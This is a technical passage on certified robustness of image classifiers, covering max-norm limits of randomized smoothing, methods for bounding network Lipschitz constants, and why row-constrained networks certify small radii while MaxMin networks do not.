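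Photographs with real extra detail may not tolerate as much noise. At a max-norm radius of 2.3/255, converted certificates from Salman and colleagues cover 58% of CIFAR-10 images and 17% of ImageNet images. Dimension explains only part of this gap, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is harder to classify even without attacks.

For smoothing with continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, *Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) bounds the Euclidean radius by 5/√d times a quantile of the noise's Euclidean norm. Gaussian noise has a Euclidean norm close to σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ whatever the value of d. The bound shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise is fixed, which means less noise per pixel in larger images. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) nevertheless takes the factor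 of 1/√d to mean that the radius diminishes as d grows.

### Converted certificates on CIFAR-10

A smoothing certificate needs a Euclidean radius of 0.435 to guarantee a max-norm radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table compares smoothing certificates converted this way with networks certified directly in the max norm, using results from 2018 to 2020.

| Method | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
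|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Salman and colleagues, best of all their models | 68.2% | 86.2% |
| Smoothing, Blum and colleagues, no extra data | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Smoothing, Salman and colleagues, no extra data | 60.8% | 82.1% |
| Direct, best ensemble | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Direct, best single network | 54.0% | 72.0% |

Among single networks trained without extra data, smoothing was ahead by 8.6 percentage points. The direct ensemble certified slightly more images than either smoothed network trained without extra data, but it was much less accurate on unperturbed images.

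The order reverses at a max-norm radius of 8/255. Without extra data, Salman and colleagues certify 24% of images at a Euclidean radius of 1.75, which converts to a max-norm radius of 8.05/255. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the network trained with interval bound propagation certifies 29.19% at 8/255. Converting Euclidean certificates therefore beat the direct methods of that period only at the small radius, and direct methods have improved since.

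The reversal is explained by the amount of noise needed. Since the certified L2 radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, certifying a max-norm radius of 8/255 requires σ of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10, nearly half the range from black to white, and at least 3.2 on ImageNet, more than three times the full range. For 2/255 on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 is enough if the predicted class gets at least 99.986% of the vote.

Later systems put a denoiser, such as a diffusion model, in front of the base classifier. A good denoiser raises the vote share p at a given σ, but the certified ℓ₂ radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p), and converting it to the max norm still divides it by √d.

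Smoothing also requires a lot of computation. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) report about 12 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, or 33 hours for the 10,000 test images. Salman and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet test images. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one pass per image, and its guarantee is certain, whereas each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

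### Using more than the vote share

The limits on the radius assume that the certificate uses only the vote share, so a certificate that uses more information about the base classifier can in principle exceed them. Dvijotham and colleagues compute many statistics of the base classifier under noise and combine them by convex optimization. According to Yang and colleagues, this improves the certified radius but takes 100 times as long as using the vote share alone.

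Another method, double sampling, takes a second vote under a different noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists it as a possible solution to the dimension limit. The second vote rules out some of the worst cases. For example, a half-space that wins 99% of the vote at noise level σ wins only 88% at 2σ. If the base classifier wins 95% at 2σ, its decision region cannot be that half-space, so the certificate no longer has to allow for it.

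Yang and colleagues also note that their theorem covers two classes, and that a certificate designed for many classes might do better. Existing certificates gain nothing from having more classes, because they bound the top two classes separately.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before adding noise, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Zeng and colleagues add noise inside the network, after an encoder with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1, so a Euclidean radius certified there also holds at the input. This cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from about 12 to 8 seconds and reduced performance by 1.5% to 5.9%, depending on the noise level σ.

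The method was designed for speed and does not remove the loss in the max norm. Even with few outputs, such an encoder can pass on the full Euclidean length of a perturbation that changes every input. Principal component analysis has the same problem if one of the directions it keeps is overall brightness.

An encoder that averages blocks of b × b pixels allows a larger max-norm radius, because averaging never increases the max norm of a perturbation. If the encoder outputs k = d/b² values and the noise on each has standard deviation σ, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p)/√k, so the divisor is √k instead of √d. Smoothing the full-size image can achieve the same radius. Adding noise of standard deviation bσ to every pixel and then averaging leaves noise of standard deviation σ on each block, and the certified radius is bσΦ⁻¹(p)/√d, which equals σΦ⁻¹(p)/√k. Averaging first takes less computation. The radius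 is larger because images that differ in a single pixel no longer have to stay distinguishable, and it is useful only if the classes can still be told apart at the lower resolution.

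## Bounding an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant in the max norm

Unlike a smoothing certificate that relies only on the vote share, a Lipschitz bound can use the network's weights. The easiest way to get one in the max norm is to multiply the layers' max-norm constants, but in a network with more than one layer this often gives a worse bound than multiplying the Euclidean constants and then multiplying by √d to convert to the max norm. Better methods bound the whole network at once, but the more accurate ones can handle only smaller networks.

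### Four norms of one matrix

A linear layer with weight matrix W turns a perturbation δ into Wδ. Its Lipschitz constant in the max norm is the row-sum norm of W, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. A perturbation attains this constant when its entries have equal magnitude and match the signs of that row. In the Euclidean norm, the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W.

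A mixed norm measures the input in one norm and the output in another. The ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm is the largest Euclidean length that Wδ can have when δ has max norm 1, and the ℓ∞→ℓ1 norm is the largest sum of absolute outputs for the same δ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, checking the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) is enough to find both norms.

| Rows of the matrix | Row-sum norm | Spectral norm | ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞→ℓ1 norm |
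|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

The row-sum norm can be larger or smaller than the spectral norm. With d inputs and k outputs, it is at most √d times the spectral norm and at least the spectral norm divided by √k.

### Multiplying row sums

Suppose a network applies the first matrix in the table twice, with no activation in between. Multiplying the two row-sum norms gives a max-norm bound of 4. Multiplying the two spectral norms gives 2, which converts to a max-norm bound of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The true max-norm constant is 2, because the matrix squared is twice the identity.

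The row-sum product is too high because no single perturbation is the worst one for both layers. The first layer maps the input (1, 1) to (2, 0), which doubles its max norm, the most that a row sum of 2 allows. To double the max norm again, the second layer would need to receive (2, 2) or (2, −2).

The gap grows quickly with width and depth. If each layer has 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, and its weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1/3,072, its spectral norm is about 2, while the absolute weights in a typical row sum to 0.8 · √3,072 ≈ 44.

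| Layers | Spectral norms multiplied, then converted | Typical row sums multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4 · 2 ≈ 111 | 44 |
| 2 | 55.4 · 2² ≈ 222 | about 2,000 |
| 3 | 55.4 · 2³ ≈ 440 | about 86,000 |

For a single layer the row sum gives the tighter bound, but from two layers on the converted bound is tighter. The conversion multiplies the bound by √d once, at the input, while the row-sum product grows by a factor of about 0.8√d at every layer. The table understates the row-sum bound, since the largest of the 3,072 row sums is about 46, which gives nearly 100,000 for three layers. Both bounds remain valid with ReLUs between the layers, because a ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 in both norms. Without ReLUs, the three matrices multiply to one whose entries again have variance of about 1/3,072, so the true constant is only about 48.

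Training could force every row sum down to 1, which would make the product 1 at any depth, but such networks can represent far fewer functions.

### A mixed norm on the first layer

The converted bound contains the factor √d times the spectral norm of the first layer. It allows for a perturbation that has Euclidean length √d and points in the direction that the layer stretches most. A perturbation of max norm 1 has that length only if all its entries are +1 or −1, and the most stretched direction may be far from any vector of that form.

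Replacing the factor with the first layer's ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm removes this slack. Multiplying by the later layers' spectral norms still gives a valid bound, because the first layer's output and the second layer's input are both measured in the ℓ2 norm. The new bound is never worse than the converted one. For the third matrix in the first table, it reduces the factor from 2 to 1.41.

The reduction is small for a random first layer. Chevet's inequality, a standard result on Gaussian matrices, bounds the average ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm of the 3,072 × 3,072 matrix by about 1.8√d ≈ 100, while the conversion gives 111. This lowers the three-layer bound from about 440 to about 400. The reduction can approach a factor of √d when the direction the matrix stretches most lies almost entirely along one input coordinate.

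### Why mixed norms are hard to compute

The row-sum norm is easy to compute because it depends only on the row with the largest absolute sum, and a perturbation whose signs match that row's entries maximizes its output. A mixed norm depends on all the rows at once, and the signs that maximize one row's output may not maximize another's. The maximum always occurs at a perturbation with entries ±1, but there are 2^d such perturbations for d inputs.

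Computing the ℓ∞→ℓ1 or ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm of a matrix exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. To see why, consider a graph written as a matrix with a column for each vertex and a row for each edge, where the row has +1 for one endpoint, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. If each vertex has an input of +1 or −1, a row's output is ±2 when the endpoints have different signs and 0 when they agree. The ℓ∞→ℓ1 norm is therefore twice the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the vertices are split in two, and the ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm is twice the square root of that number. Finding this number is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard.

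A semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound in polynomial time. It replaces each sign with a unit vector, in as many dimensions as necessary, and each product of two signs with the inner product of their vectors. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the relaxed maximum is at least the true one. For a triangle, the best choice of signs differs across two of the three edges, so the ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The relaxation places three vectors 120 degrees apart and gives an upper bound of 3.

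Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, use two classical results that bound how much such a relaxation can overestimate the norm. For the ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm, the factor is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. For the ℓ∞→ℓ1 norm, it is at most Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but below 1.783. Neither bound depends on the size of the matrix. Approximating the norm within a smaller factor is NP-hard for ℓ∞→ℓ2, and also for ℓ∞→ℓ1 if the unique games conjecture is true.

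### Two-layer networks

A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output has the gradient Wᵀdiag(y)u, where W holds the first layer's weights, u holds the second layer's, and each entry of y is 1 if that ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The max-norm Lipschitz constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of this gradient over the on/off patterns that some input produces. Most methods maximize over every pattern, including those that no input produces. Wang and colleagues call this maximum the formal global Lipschitz constant. It is an upper bound on the true constant.

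The formal constant is nearly an ℓ∞→ℓ1 norm, except that the entries of y are 0 or 1 instead of ±1. Wang and colleagues write each entry as (1 + t)/2, where t is ±1, and add one more sign variable to absorb the constant term. The factor of 1.783 then applies to the formal constant as well.

Their relaxation is the one that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had introduced in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) without a guarantee on its accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained with it, since the bound is differentiable in the weights. On MNIST, they obtained a network with one hidden layer and a proof that no attack of max norm at most 0.1 can raise its test error above 35%.

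Wang and colleagues ran GeoLIP, their implementation of the relaxations, on five ordinarily trained MNIST networks. They also computed the networks' Euclidean constants with LipSDP, the semidefinite method from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Multiplying those constants by √784 = 28 gives max-norm bounds, and comparing these with GeoLIP's shows how much the conversion loses on trained networks. The table also includes LiPopt, Latorre and colleagues' method, at its lowest setting.

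| Hidden units | Largest gradient found by sampling | GeoLIP | LipSDP × 28 | LiPopt | Spectral norms multiplied × 28 | Row sums multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 135 | 142 | 183 | 180 | 309 | 412 |
| 16 | 175 | 185 | 246 | 259 | 390 | 579 |
| 64 | 254 | 288 | 352 | 510 | 630 | 1,208 |
| 128 | 266 | 346 | 426 | 780 | 867 | 2,004 |
| 256 | 307 | 425 | 521 | 1,012 | 1,000 | 2,697 |

The converted spectral product is lower than the row-sum product for every network, and the gap grows with width, as in the random example. The converted LipSDP bound is only 22% to 33% above GeoLIP's. It is also lower than LiPopt's on four of the five networks, although Latorre and colleagues had described converted bounds as rather loose and left LipSDP out of their MNIST comparison because of the input dimension.

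In the samples, the largest ℓ1 gradient norm was 20 to 21 times the largest Euclidean gradient norm, compared with 22 for a Gaussian gradient and √d = 28 in the worst case. Ordinary training on MNIST therefore left the ratio close to its Gaussian value, and √d overstated the increase in the Lipschitz constant from the Euclidean norm to the max norm by about a third.

Even the best of these constants give weak certificates. If every class score has a max-norm constant of 425, certifying a radius of 0.1 requires a score margin of 85.

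### From two layers to eight

With more layers, the gradient contains products of on/off variables from different layers, and no one has proved a constant-factor guarantee for relaxing them. GeoLIP avoids these products by tracking changes forward through the network. If a ReLU's input changes by a, its output changes by some r between 0 and a, so r(a − r) ≥ 0. GeoLIP combines this inequality for every ReLU with δ_j² ≤ 1 for every input, and bounds the largest output change they allow. The bound comes from adding the inequalities with nonnegative weights, which a semidefinite program chooses to make the bound as small as possible.

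LipSDP uses the same inequalities for the ReLUs as GeoLIP but limits the input with the single condition δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ 1. Converting its bound to the max norm amounts to replacing the 1 with d. The resulting condition is the sum of GeoLIP's input conditions with equal weights. GeoLIP also allows unequal weights, so its bound is never worse than the converted one. This holds for the version of LipSDP with one multiplier per unit. Pauli and colleagues showed that a supposedly sharper version does not always give an upper bound.

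| Layers (64 units in each hidden layer) | Largest gradient found by sampling | GeoLIP | Row sums multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 312 | 529 | 9,024 |
| 7 | 1,169 | 5,157 | 14 million |
| 8 | 1,131 | 8,327 | 82 million |

GeoLIP took about five and a half minutes per class for the eight-layer network. Its bound is 1.7 times the sampled value for the three-layer network and 7.4 times for the eight-layer network. Part of this gap may come from sampling, which can miss the largest gradient, and part from on/off patterns that no input produces.

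LiPopt handles the products directly. The change in the output is a polynomial in the perturbation and the slopes of the activations, with a degree equal to the number of layers. To prove that the polynomial never exceeds some value λ, LiPopt writes the difference as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For example, if x and y lie between 0 and 1, then

1 − xy = (1 − x) + x(1 − y),

and neither term on the right can be negative, so xy is at most 1. Finding the smallest λ that has such a proof is a linear program. Allowing terms of higher degree gives tighter bounds, which converge to the polynomial's true maximum, but the degree must be at least the number of layers.

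The size of the linear program limits the method. For an MNIST network with 100 hidden units, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million possible terms at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. Wang and colleagues could run only degree 2, because degree 3 would have taken at least 200 hours on their smallest network.

If most weights are zero, LiPopt can leave out most of the terms. Latorre and colleagues trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. Sampling gave a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 84.2, so the true Lipschitz constant is at least 84.2. LiPopt gave upper bounds of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4, the second within 5% of the true constant. A semidefinite relaxation gave 98.8, and the product of row sums gave 691.5. LiPopt's theory requires activations that are differentiable everywhere, which excludes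 ReLU.

*Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) compares LiPopt with a newer relaxation of the same kind of problem. On random networks with two layers of 80 units, the newer relaxation gave much tighter bounds than LiPopt at degree 3 and took less time. At degree 4, LiPopt gave the tighter bounds, but it was slower and ran out of memory as the networks became more densely connected. On a trained network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, LiPopt ran out of memory at degree 3.

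### Exact constants for small networks

Jordan and Dimakis compute the true constant by considering only the on/off patterns that inputs can produce. Their method, LipMIP, assigns each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable and uses linear inequalities to tie that variable to the ReLU's input. It then maximizes the ℓ1 norm of the gradient over all inputs in a chosen region. Solving this mixed-integer program can take exponential time, but stopping early still gives a valid upper bound.

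They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the max-norm constant of every ReLU network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. Wang and colleagues' factor of 1.783 is consistent with this result because it applies to the formal constant of two-layer networks, which can be much larger than the true constant.

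Jordan and Dimakis know the exact Lipschitz constant, so they can measure the errors of other methods. They used networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units. For MNIST networks that separated 1s from 7s, they computed the constant over a max-norm ball of radius 0.1. For networks trained on synthetic data with ten inputs, they computed it over the whole unit cube.

| Method | Error on MNIST | Error on synthetic data |
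|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient found by sampling | −42% | −33% |
| LipMIP with fractional on/off variables | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip, which bounds the gradient layer by layer | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% |
| Layer norms multiplied, then × √d | +213% | +997% |

LipMIP took about 70 seconds on MNIST and FastLip about 2 milliseconds. LipSDP does poorly on MNIST but best among the upper bounds on the synthetic data, for two likely reasons. First, converting to the max norm multiplies its bound by at most 3.2 with the synthetic data's ten inputs, compared with 28 on MNIST. Second, LipSDP bounds the constant over all possible inputs, which puts it at a greater disadvantage when the comparison covers only a small ball.

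The sampling errors matter for the GeoLIP results too. If sampling underestimated the Lipschitz constant by 42% there, the error would explain the whole gap at three layers but not the whole gap at eight.

On a synthetic dataset, Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the exact constant during training and found that it rose, as did the errors of the other estimates. Training on attacked images kept the constant lowest, while penalizing large weights made it higher than using no regularization. An estimate whose error grows during training cannot reliably detect such effects.

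### Local constants for larger networks

Certifying the prediction at one image requires a Lipschitz constant only for inputs near that image. If L is the max-norm constant inside a ball of radius ε and m is the score margin at the centre, no perturbation smaller than both ε and m/(2L) changes the prediction. In a small ball, many ReLUs are always on or always off, so their slopes are known. The remaining slopes lie between 0 and 1.

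In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) bound the largest absolute row sum of the matrix of derivatives of all the scores over such a ball. Backpropagation builds this matrix from the last layer to the first, multiplying by weights and by ReLU slopes. Shi and colleagues replace each nonlinear step with linear upper and lower bounds. For example, if a derivative J lies between −1 and 3, then |J| is at most 0.5·J + 1.5, the line that meets |J| at both ends of that range. Substituting these bounds layer by layer leads back to the last layer, whose derivatives are its weights.

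RecurJac, an earlier method, is a special case of Shi and colleagues' method that uses fixed ranges in some places instead of linear bounds. Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve the dependence between derivatives in different layers, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. If time allows, Shi and colleagues' method can also split a ReLU that could be either on or off into those two cases and bound each separately.

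Shi and colleagues report bounds comparable to the exact ones on tiny networks, and tighter bounds than earlier relaxations on larger networks, including convolutional networks that the earlier methods could not handle. However, the computation has to be repeated for every image, whereas a global constant applies to the whole test set.

### Results from 2026

The layer product remains the standard starting point for very large networks. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on language models stored at very low numerical precision, calls it the simplest upper bound but significantly loose. The paper then measures smoothness with a quantity that does not strictly meet the definition of a Lipschitz constant, so it can be used to compare models but not to certify a prediction.

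Luo and colleagues tighten the product by correcting the constants of two activations, which earlier papers had given as 1. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, and softmax's is 1/2. They work in the Euclidean norm, but both values also hold in the max norm. The sigmoid acts on each entry separately, so its constant is the same in both norms. If softmax gives class i the probability p, the absolute derivatives in row i of its Jacobian sum to 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. With three sigmoid layers, the correction divides both the row-sum product and the Euclidean product by 64, so the row-sum product is still worse by the same factor.

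### Implicit networks

A network can also avoid the product of layer constants by having no stack of layers. An implicit network computes a hidden state x that satisfies

x = φ(Ax + Bu + b),

where u is the input and φ is an activation, such as ReLU, with slopes between 0 and 1. The output is a linear function Cx + c. Such a network behaves like an infinitely deep one that uses the same weights in every layer. The equation needs exactly one solution, and a simple way to ensure that is to keep the row-sum norm of A below 1.

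Jafarpour and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, use a weaker condition. They replace the row-sum norm with the matrix measure μ(A), the largest value over all rows i of

A_ii + (the sum of |A_ij| over all j other than i),

and require μ(A) < 1. The diagonal entry keeps its sign, so a strongly negative one can offset large entries elsewhere in the row. For example, the matrix with rows (−2, 2.5) and (0, 0.5) has a row-sum norm of 4.5 but a matrix measure of 0.5. Repeatedly applying the equation may then fail to converge, but moving only part of the way to the new value at each step does converge if the steps are small enough.

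The same condition bounds the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the input changes by δ, and let D be the largest absolute change in any entry of x. If that entry is i and it rises by D, then its value before the activation must rise by at least D, because the activation's slope is at most 1. The other entries of x change by at most D each, so

D ≤ μ(A)·D + β·‖δ‖∞,

where β is the row-sum norm of B. Rearranging gives D ≤ β‖δ‖∞/(1 − μ(A)), and the case where the entry falls is the same with the signs reversed. The output's max-norm constant is therefore at most β times the row-sum norm of C, divided by 1 − μ(A). For the matrix in the example, the division doubles the product of the two row-sum norms.

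Jafarpour and colleagues added this bound to the training objective. They report that implicit models with smaller bounds were more accurate and more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound contains only two row-sum norms, no matter how many steps the network takes to find x. But B still has one column per input, so with d inputs and weights of the usual random size, its row sums again grow as √d.

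## Why limiting weights row by row gives weak max-norm classifiers

The simplest way to make a network 1-Lipschitz in the max norm is to limit the sum of absolute weights in each row of every weight matrix to 1. Certifying a prediction then requires only its score margin, but the constraint makes the margins small. On some Boolean datasets with d inputs, no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d) for all examples at once, while the nearest-example classifier certifies 1/2.

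### Training under row limits

In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) treated training with a bounded Lipschitz constant as a constrained optimization problem. They solved it with projected gradient steps, which move the weights back into the allowed set after each ordinary update. They wanted to improve accuracy on new data rather than produce certificates, and their method did about as well as the best regularizers of the time. Constraints on weights remain common, and Luo and colleagues list them as one of five families of methods for controlling Lipschitz constants.

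In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil and colleagues project each row separately, replacing it with the nearest row in Euclidean distance whose absolute weights sum to at most 1. A row that already meets this limit stays as it is. Otherwise, the projection subtracts the same amount τ from every absolute weight, sets negative results to zero and restores the original signs, with τ chosen so that the new absolute weights sum to 1.

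For example, the absolute weights in the row (0.9, −0.6, 0.2) sum to 1.7, which is over the limit of 1. Keeping all three weights would require τ = 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23, which is more than the smallest absolute weight, 0.2, so that weight becomes zero. Keeping the other two requires τ = (0.9 + 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.25, so the projected row is (0.65, −0.35, 0). Dividing the row by 1.7 would also satisfy the limit, but it would move the row further. The algorithm printed in the paper's appendix omits the steps for signs, so it works only for rows without negative weights.

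Row limits alone reduce accuracy only slightly. Anil and colleagues report an MNIST test error of 2.25% for a ReLU network with row limits and 1.61% for one without. They multiplied the outputs by a constant to allow a larger Lipschitz constant. This scaling does not change the certified radii, because the margins grow by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant.

Rescaling can make any ReLU network satisfy the row limits without changing its predictions. Because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for every positive c, dividing a layer's weights by a positive constant and adjusting the biases to match only scales the network's scores. The row limits therefore restrict the size of a ReLU network's margins, but not which classes it can predict.

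### The limit for logical AND

Zhang and colleagues studied networks with row sums of at most 1 and elementwise 1-Lipschitz activations. They labeled Boolean data with a symmetric Boolean function, which depends only on how many inputs are 1. Examples are AND, OR, majority and parity.

For every symmetric Boolean function that is not constant, they prove that some dataset limits the certified radius of these row-constrained networks to 1/(2d).

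The proof is easiest to follow for AND, which is 1 only if all d inputs are 1. Let u be the all-ones input, which has label 1. Let vᵢ be the same input with entry i set to 0, which has label 0. For any unit in the network, let cᵢ be the absolute change in the unit's value between u and vᵢ. Then

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d ≤ 1.

The inequality holds for the inputs themselves, because input i changes by 1 between u and vᵢ and is the same in u and every other vₖ. Suppose it holds for every unit in one layer, and consider a unit in the next layer with weights w₁, …, w_n. Its activation is 1-Lipschitz, so between u and vᵢ its value changes by at most the sum over j of |w_j| times the size of the change in previous unit j. Over all d inputs vᵢ, the changes in previous unit j total at most 1, so that unit contributes at most |w_j|. The new unit's changes therefore total at most |w₁| + … + |w_n|, which is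 at most 1. By induction, the inequality holds for every unit.

For each class score, the d changes therefore sum to at most 1, so the changes in both scores sum to at most 2. For some i, then, the two scores together change by at most 2/d. The classifier must predict label 1 at u and label 0 at vᵢ, so this combined change must be at least the sum of the margins at u and vᵢ. One of these margins is therefore at most 1/d, and its certified radius, half the margin, is at most 1/(2d).

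The limit is 0.00064 for the 784 inputs of an MNIST image and 0.00016, or 0.04 of a brightness level, for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general case the same way. If a symmetric function is not constant, then for some p, inputs with p ones have a different label from inputs with p − 1 ones. The proof uses all pairs of such inputs that differ in a single entry. Each entry differs in exactly 1/d of the pairs, so the average change in a score is again at most 1/d. For AND, p equals d, which gives the d pairs used above.

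The AND dataset needs only d + 1 examples, but the dataset for majority grows exponentially with d. Zhang and colleagues also show that d + 1 examples are always enough to limit the radius to 1/d.

A single layer that averages the inputs achieves 1/(2d) for AND. If s is the average minus 1 plus 1/(2d), then s is 1/(2d) at u and −1/(2d) at each vᵢ. Using s and −s as the two scores gives a margin of 1/d.

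### When the limit matters

A row that responds to all d inputs has an average absolute weight of at most 1/d, so changing one input barely affects the unit. This is a problem when any one of many inputs can change the label. It is harmless if a single known input determines the label, because the row can put all its weight on that input and certify a radius of 1/2. It is also harmless if the two classes are all zeros and all ones, because averaging the inputs certifies the same radius.

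The same argument gives a limit for real images. If we pair images from two classes and no pixel value has an average absolute difference above a over all the pairs, a row-constrained network cannot certify a radius above a/2 for every image in the pairs. The nearest-example classifier depends instead on the largest difference within each pair, which may be in a different pixel each time.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains poor results on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. But images of different digits usually differ in many pixels, and these are often the same pixels from one pair of images to the next, so the limit for MNIST may be far above 0.00064.

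The theorem also limits only the certificate, and the true distance to the decision boundary can be larger. The AND of two inputs shows this, using the identity

min(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2.

The minimum of two inputs can be written as min(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2. One hidden layer with absolute-value activations can compute both terms on the right using weights whose absolute values sum to 1 in each row, plus a bias that keeps the first term positive. Subtracting the second term from the first requires output weights of 1 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2. The row limit allows only 1/2 and −1/2, so the network outputs min(x₁, x₂)/2.

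Let s be this output minus 1/4, and let the two scores be s and −s. The margin is 1/2 at every corner, so the certified radius is 1/4, which equals 1/(2d). But the network predicts 1 whenever the smaller input is above 1/2, so its true radius is 1/2. The certified radius is half the true one because the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, but the row sums only bound it by 1.

### Order statistics

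An order statistic is the k-th largest entry of a vector. On Boolean inputs, it is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1, so the maximum is OR and the minimum is AND. Every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz in the max norm, because changing each entry by at most ε moves the k-th largest by at most ε.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a row-constrained network of any size, used to approximate an order statistic on the unit cube, has an error of at least

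1/2 − 1/(2d)

at some input. For the minimum, this follows directly from the AND proof. The minimum falls by 1 between u and every vᵢ, but the network's output changes by at most 1/d for at least one of them. The errors at those two inputs sum to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least half of that.

The error is at least 0.25 with two inputs and at least 0.4994 with 784. Always outputting 1/2 has an error of at most 0.5, so a row-constrained network can hardly improve on a constant when d is large. The failure also extends beyond isolated corners, because for every d above 1 the error is at least 0.05 throughout some cube of side at least 0.1.

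### Why shrinking gradients are not the cause

Earlier papers attributed this weakness to the activation function. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that a ReLU network cannot represent |x| if the row-sum norms of its weight matrices have a product below 2. The obvious construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a product of exactly 2. For functions on a line, they add the sizes of all the changes in slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends. This total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|, and it cannot exceed 2k for a ReLU network with a product of k. A sine wave never has a slope steeper than 1, but its slope keeps changing, so no finite product is enough to approximate it closely along the whole line.

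*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* attributes such failures to shrinking gradients. A ReLU that is off blocks the gradient, so a network can keep its full slope only if every ReLU that affects the output is on, which makes the network linear. Anil and colleagues prove this for Euclidean limits on the weights and any nondecreasing activation applied to each unit separately. On MNIST, they allowed a ReLU network a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 10, but its gradients over the training data reached only about 8.

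The absolute value avoids losing gradient because its slope is always 1 or −1, but the network that uses it to compute min(x₁, x₂)/2 still loses half its output, so lost gradient is not the whole problem. The AND proof covers every 1-Lipschitz activation applied to one unit at a time.

Neumayer and colleagues showed in 2022 that a suitable activation with three linear pieces is enough to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of one input, but they left higher dimensions open. According to Zhang and colleagues, such an activation is not enough even for two inputs, because the weights are limited. A row-constrained layer has to scale two signals down before it can add them, whatever activation came before.

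### Sorting units instead

The theorem does not apply to the GroupSort activation, because GroupSort acts on several units at once, sorting them within groups. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and outputs the larger and smaller value of each pair. MaxMin gives |x| from the inputs x and −x, and the exact minimum from the inputs x₁ and x₂, with row sums of 1 in both cases.

The bound on the changes no longer holds because the minimum of two units can equal one unit for some of the vᵢ and the other unit for the rest. With two inputs, for example, min(x₁, x₂) changes by 1 for both v₁ and v₂, so the changes sum to 2.

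Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks with row limits can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in the max norm on a bounded set, given enough layers and units. The main step is to show that if such networks can represent two functions, they can also represent the functions' maximum and minimum. Placing the two networks side by side in larger matrices leaves every row sum unchanged, and a final MaxMin takes the maximum and minimum of their outputs.

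### How deep a MaxMin network has to be

Each MaxMin activation can at most double the sum of the changes. A network with M weight layers has M − 1 of these activations, so the sum is at most 2^(M−1). The sum must reach d for the network to represent the minimum of d inputs. Zhang and colleagues use this bound to prove that a MaxMin network needs more than log₂ d layers to approximate any order statistic closely. With M layers, the largest error is at least 1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

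By the same reasoning, the certified radius on the AND data is at most 2^(M−1)/(2d) or 1/2, whichever is smaller. The table gives this limit for 784 inputs.

| Weight layers | Largest possible sum of changes | Limit on certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 0.5 |

Eleven layers are enough for AND, because ten rounds of pairwise comparison find the smallest of 784 values. For the other order statistics, a sorting network built from MaxMin pairs needs depth of order log d.

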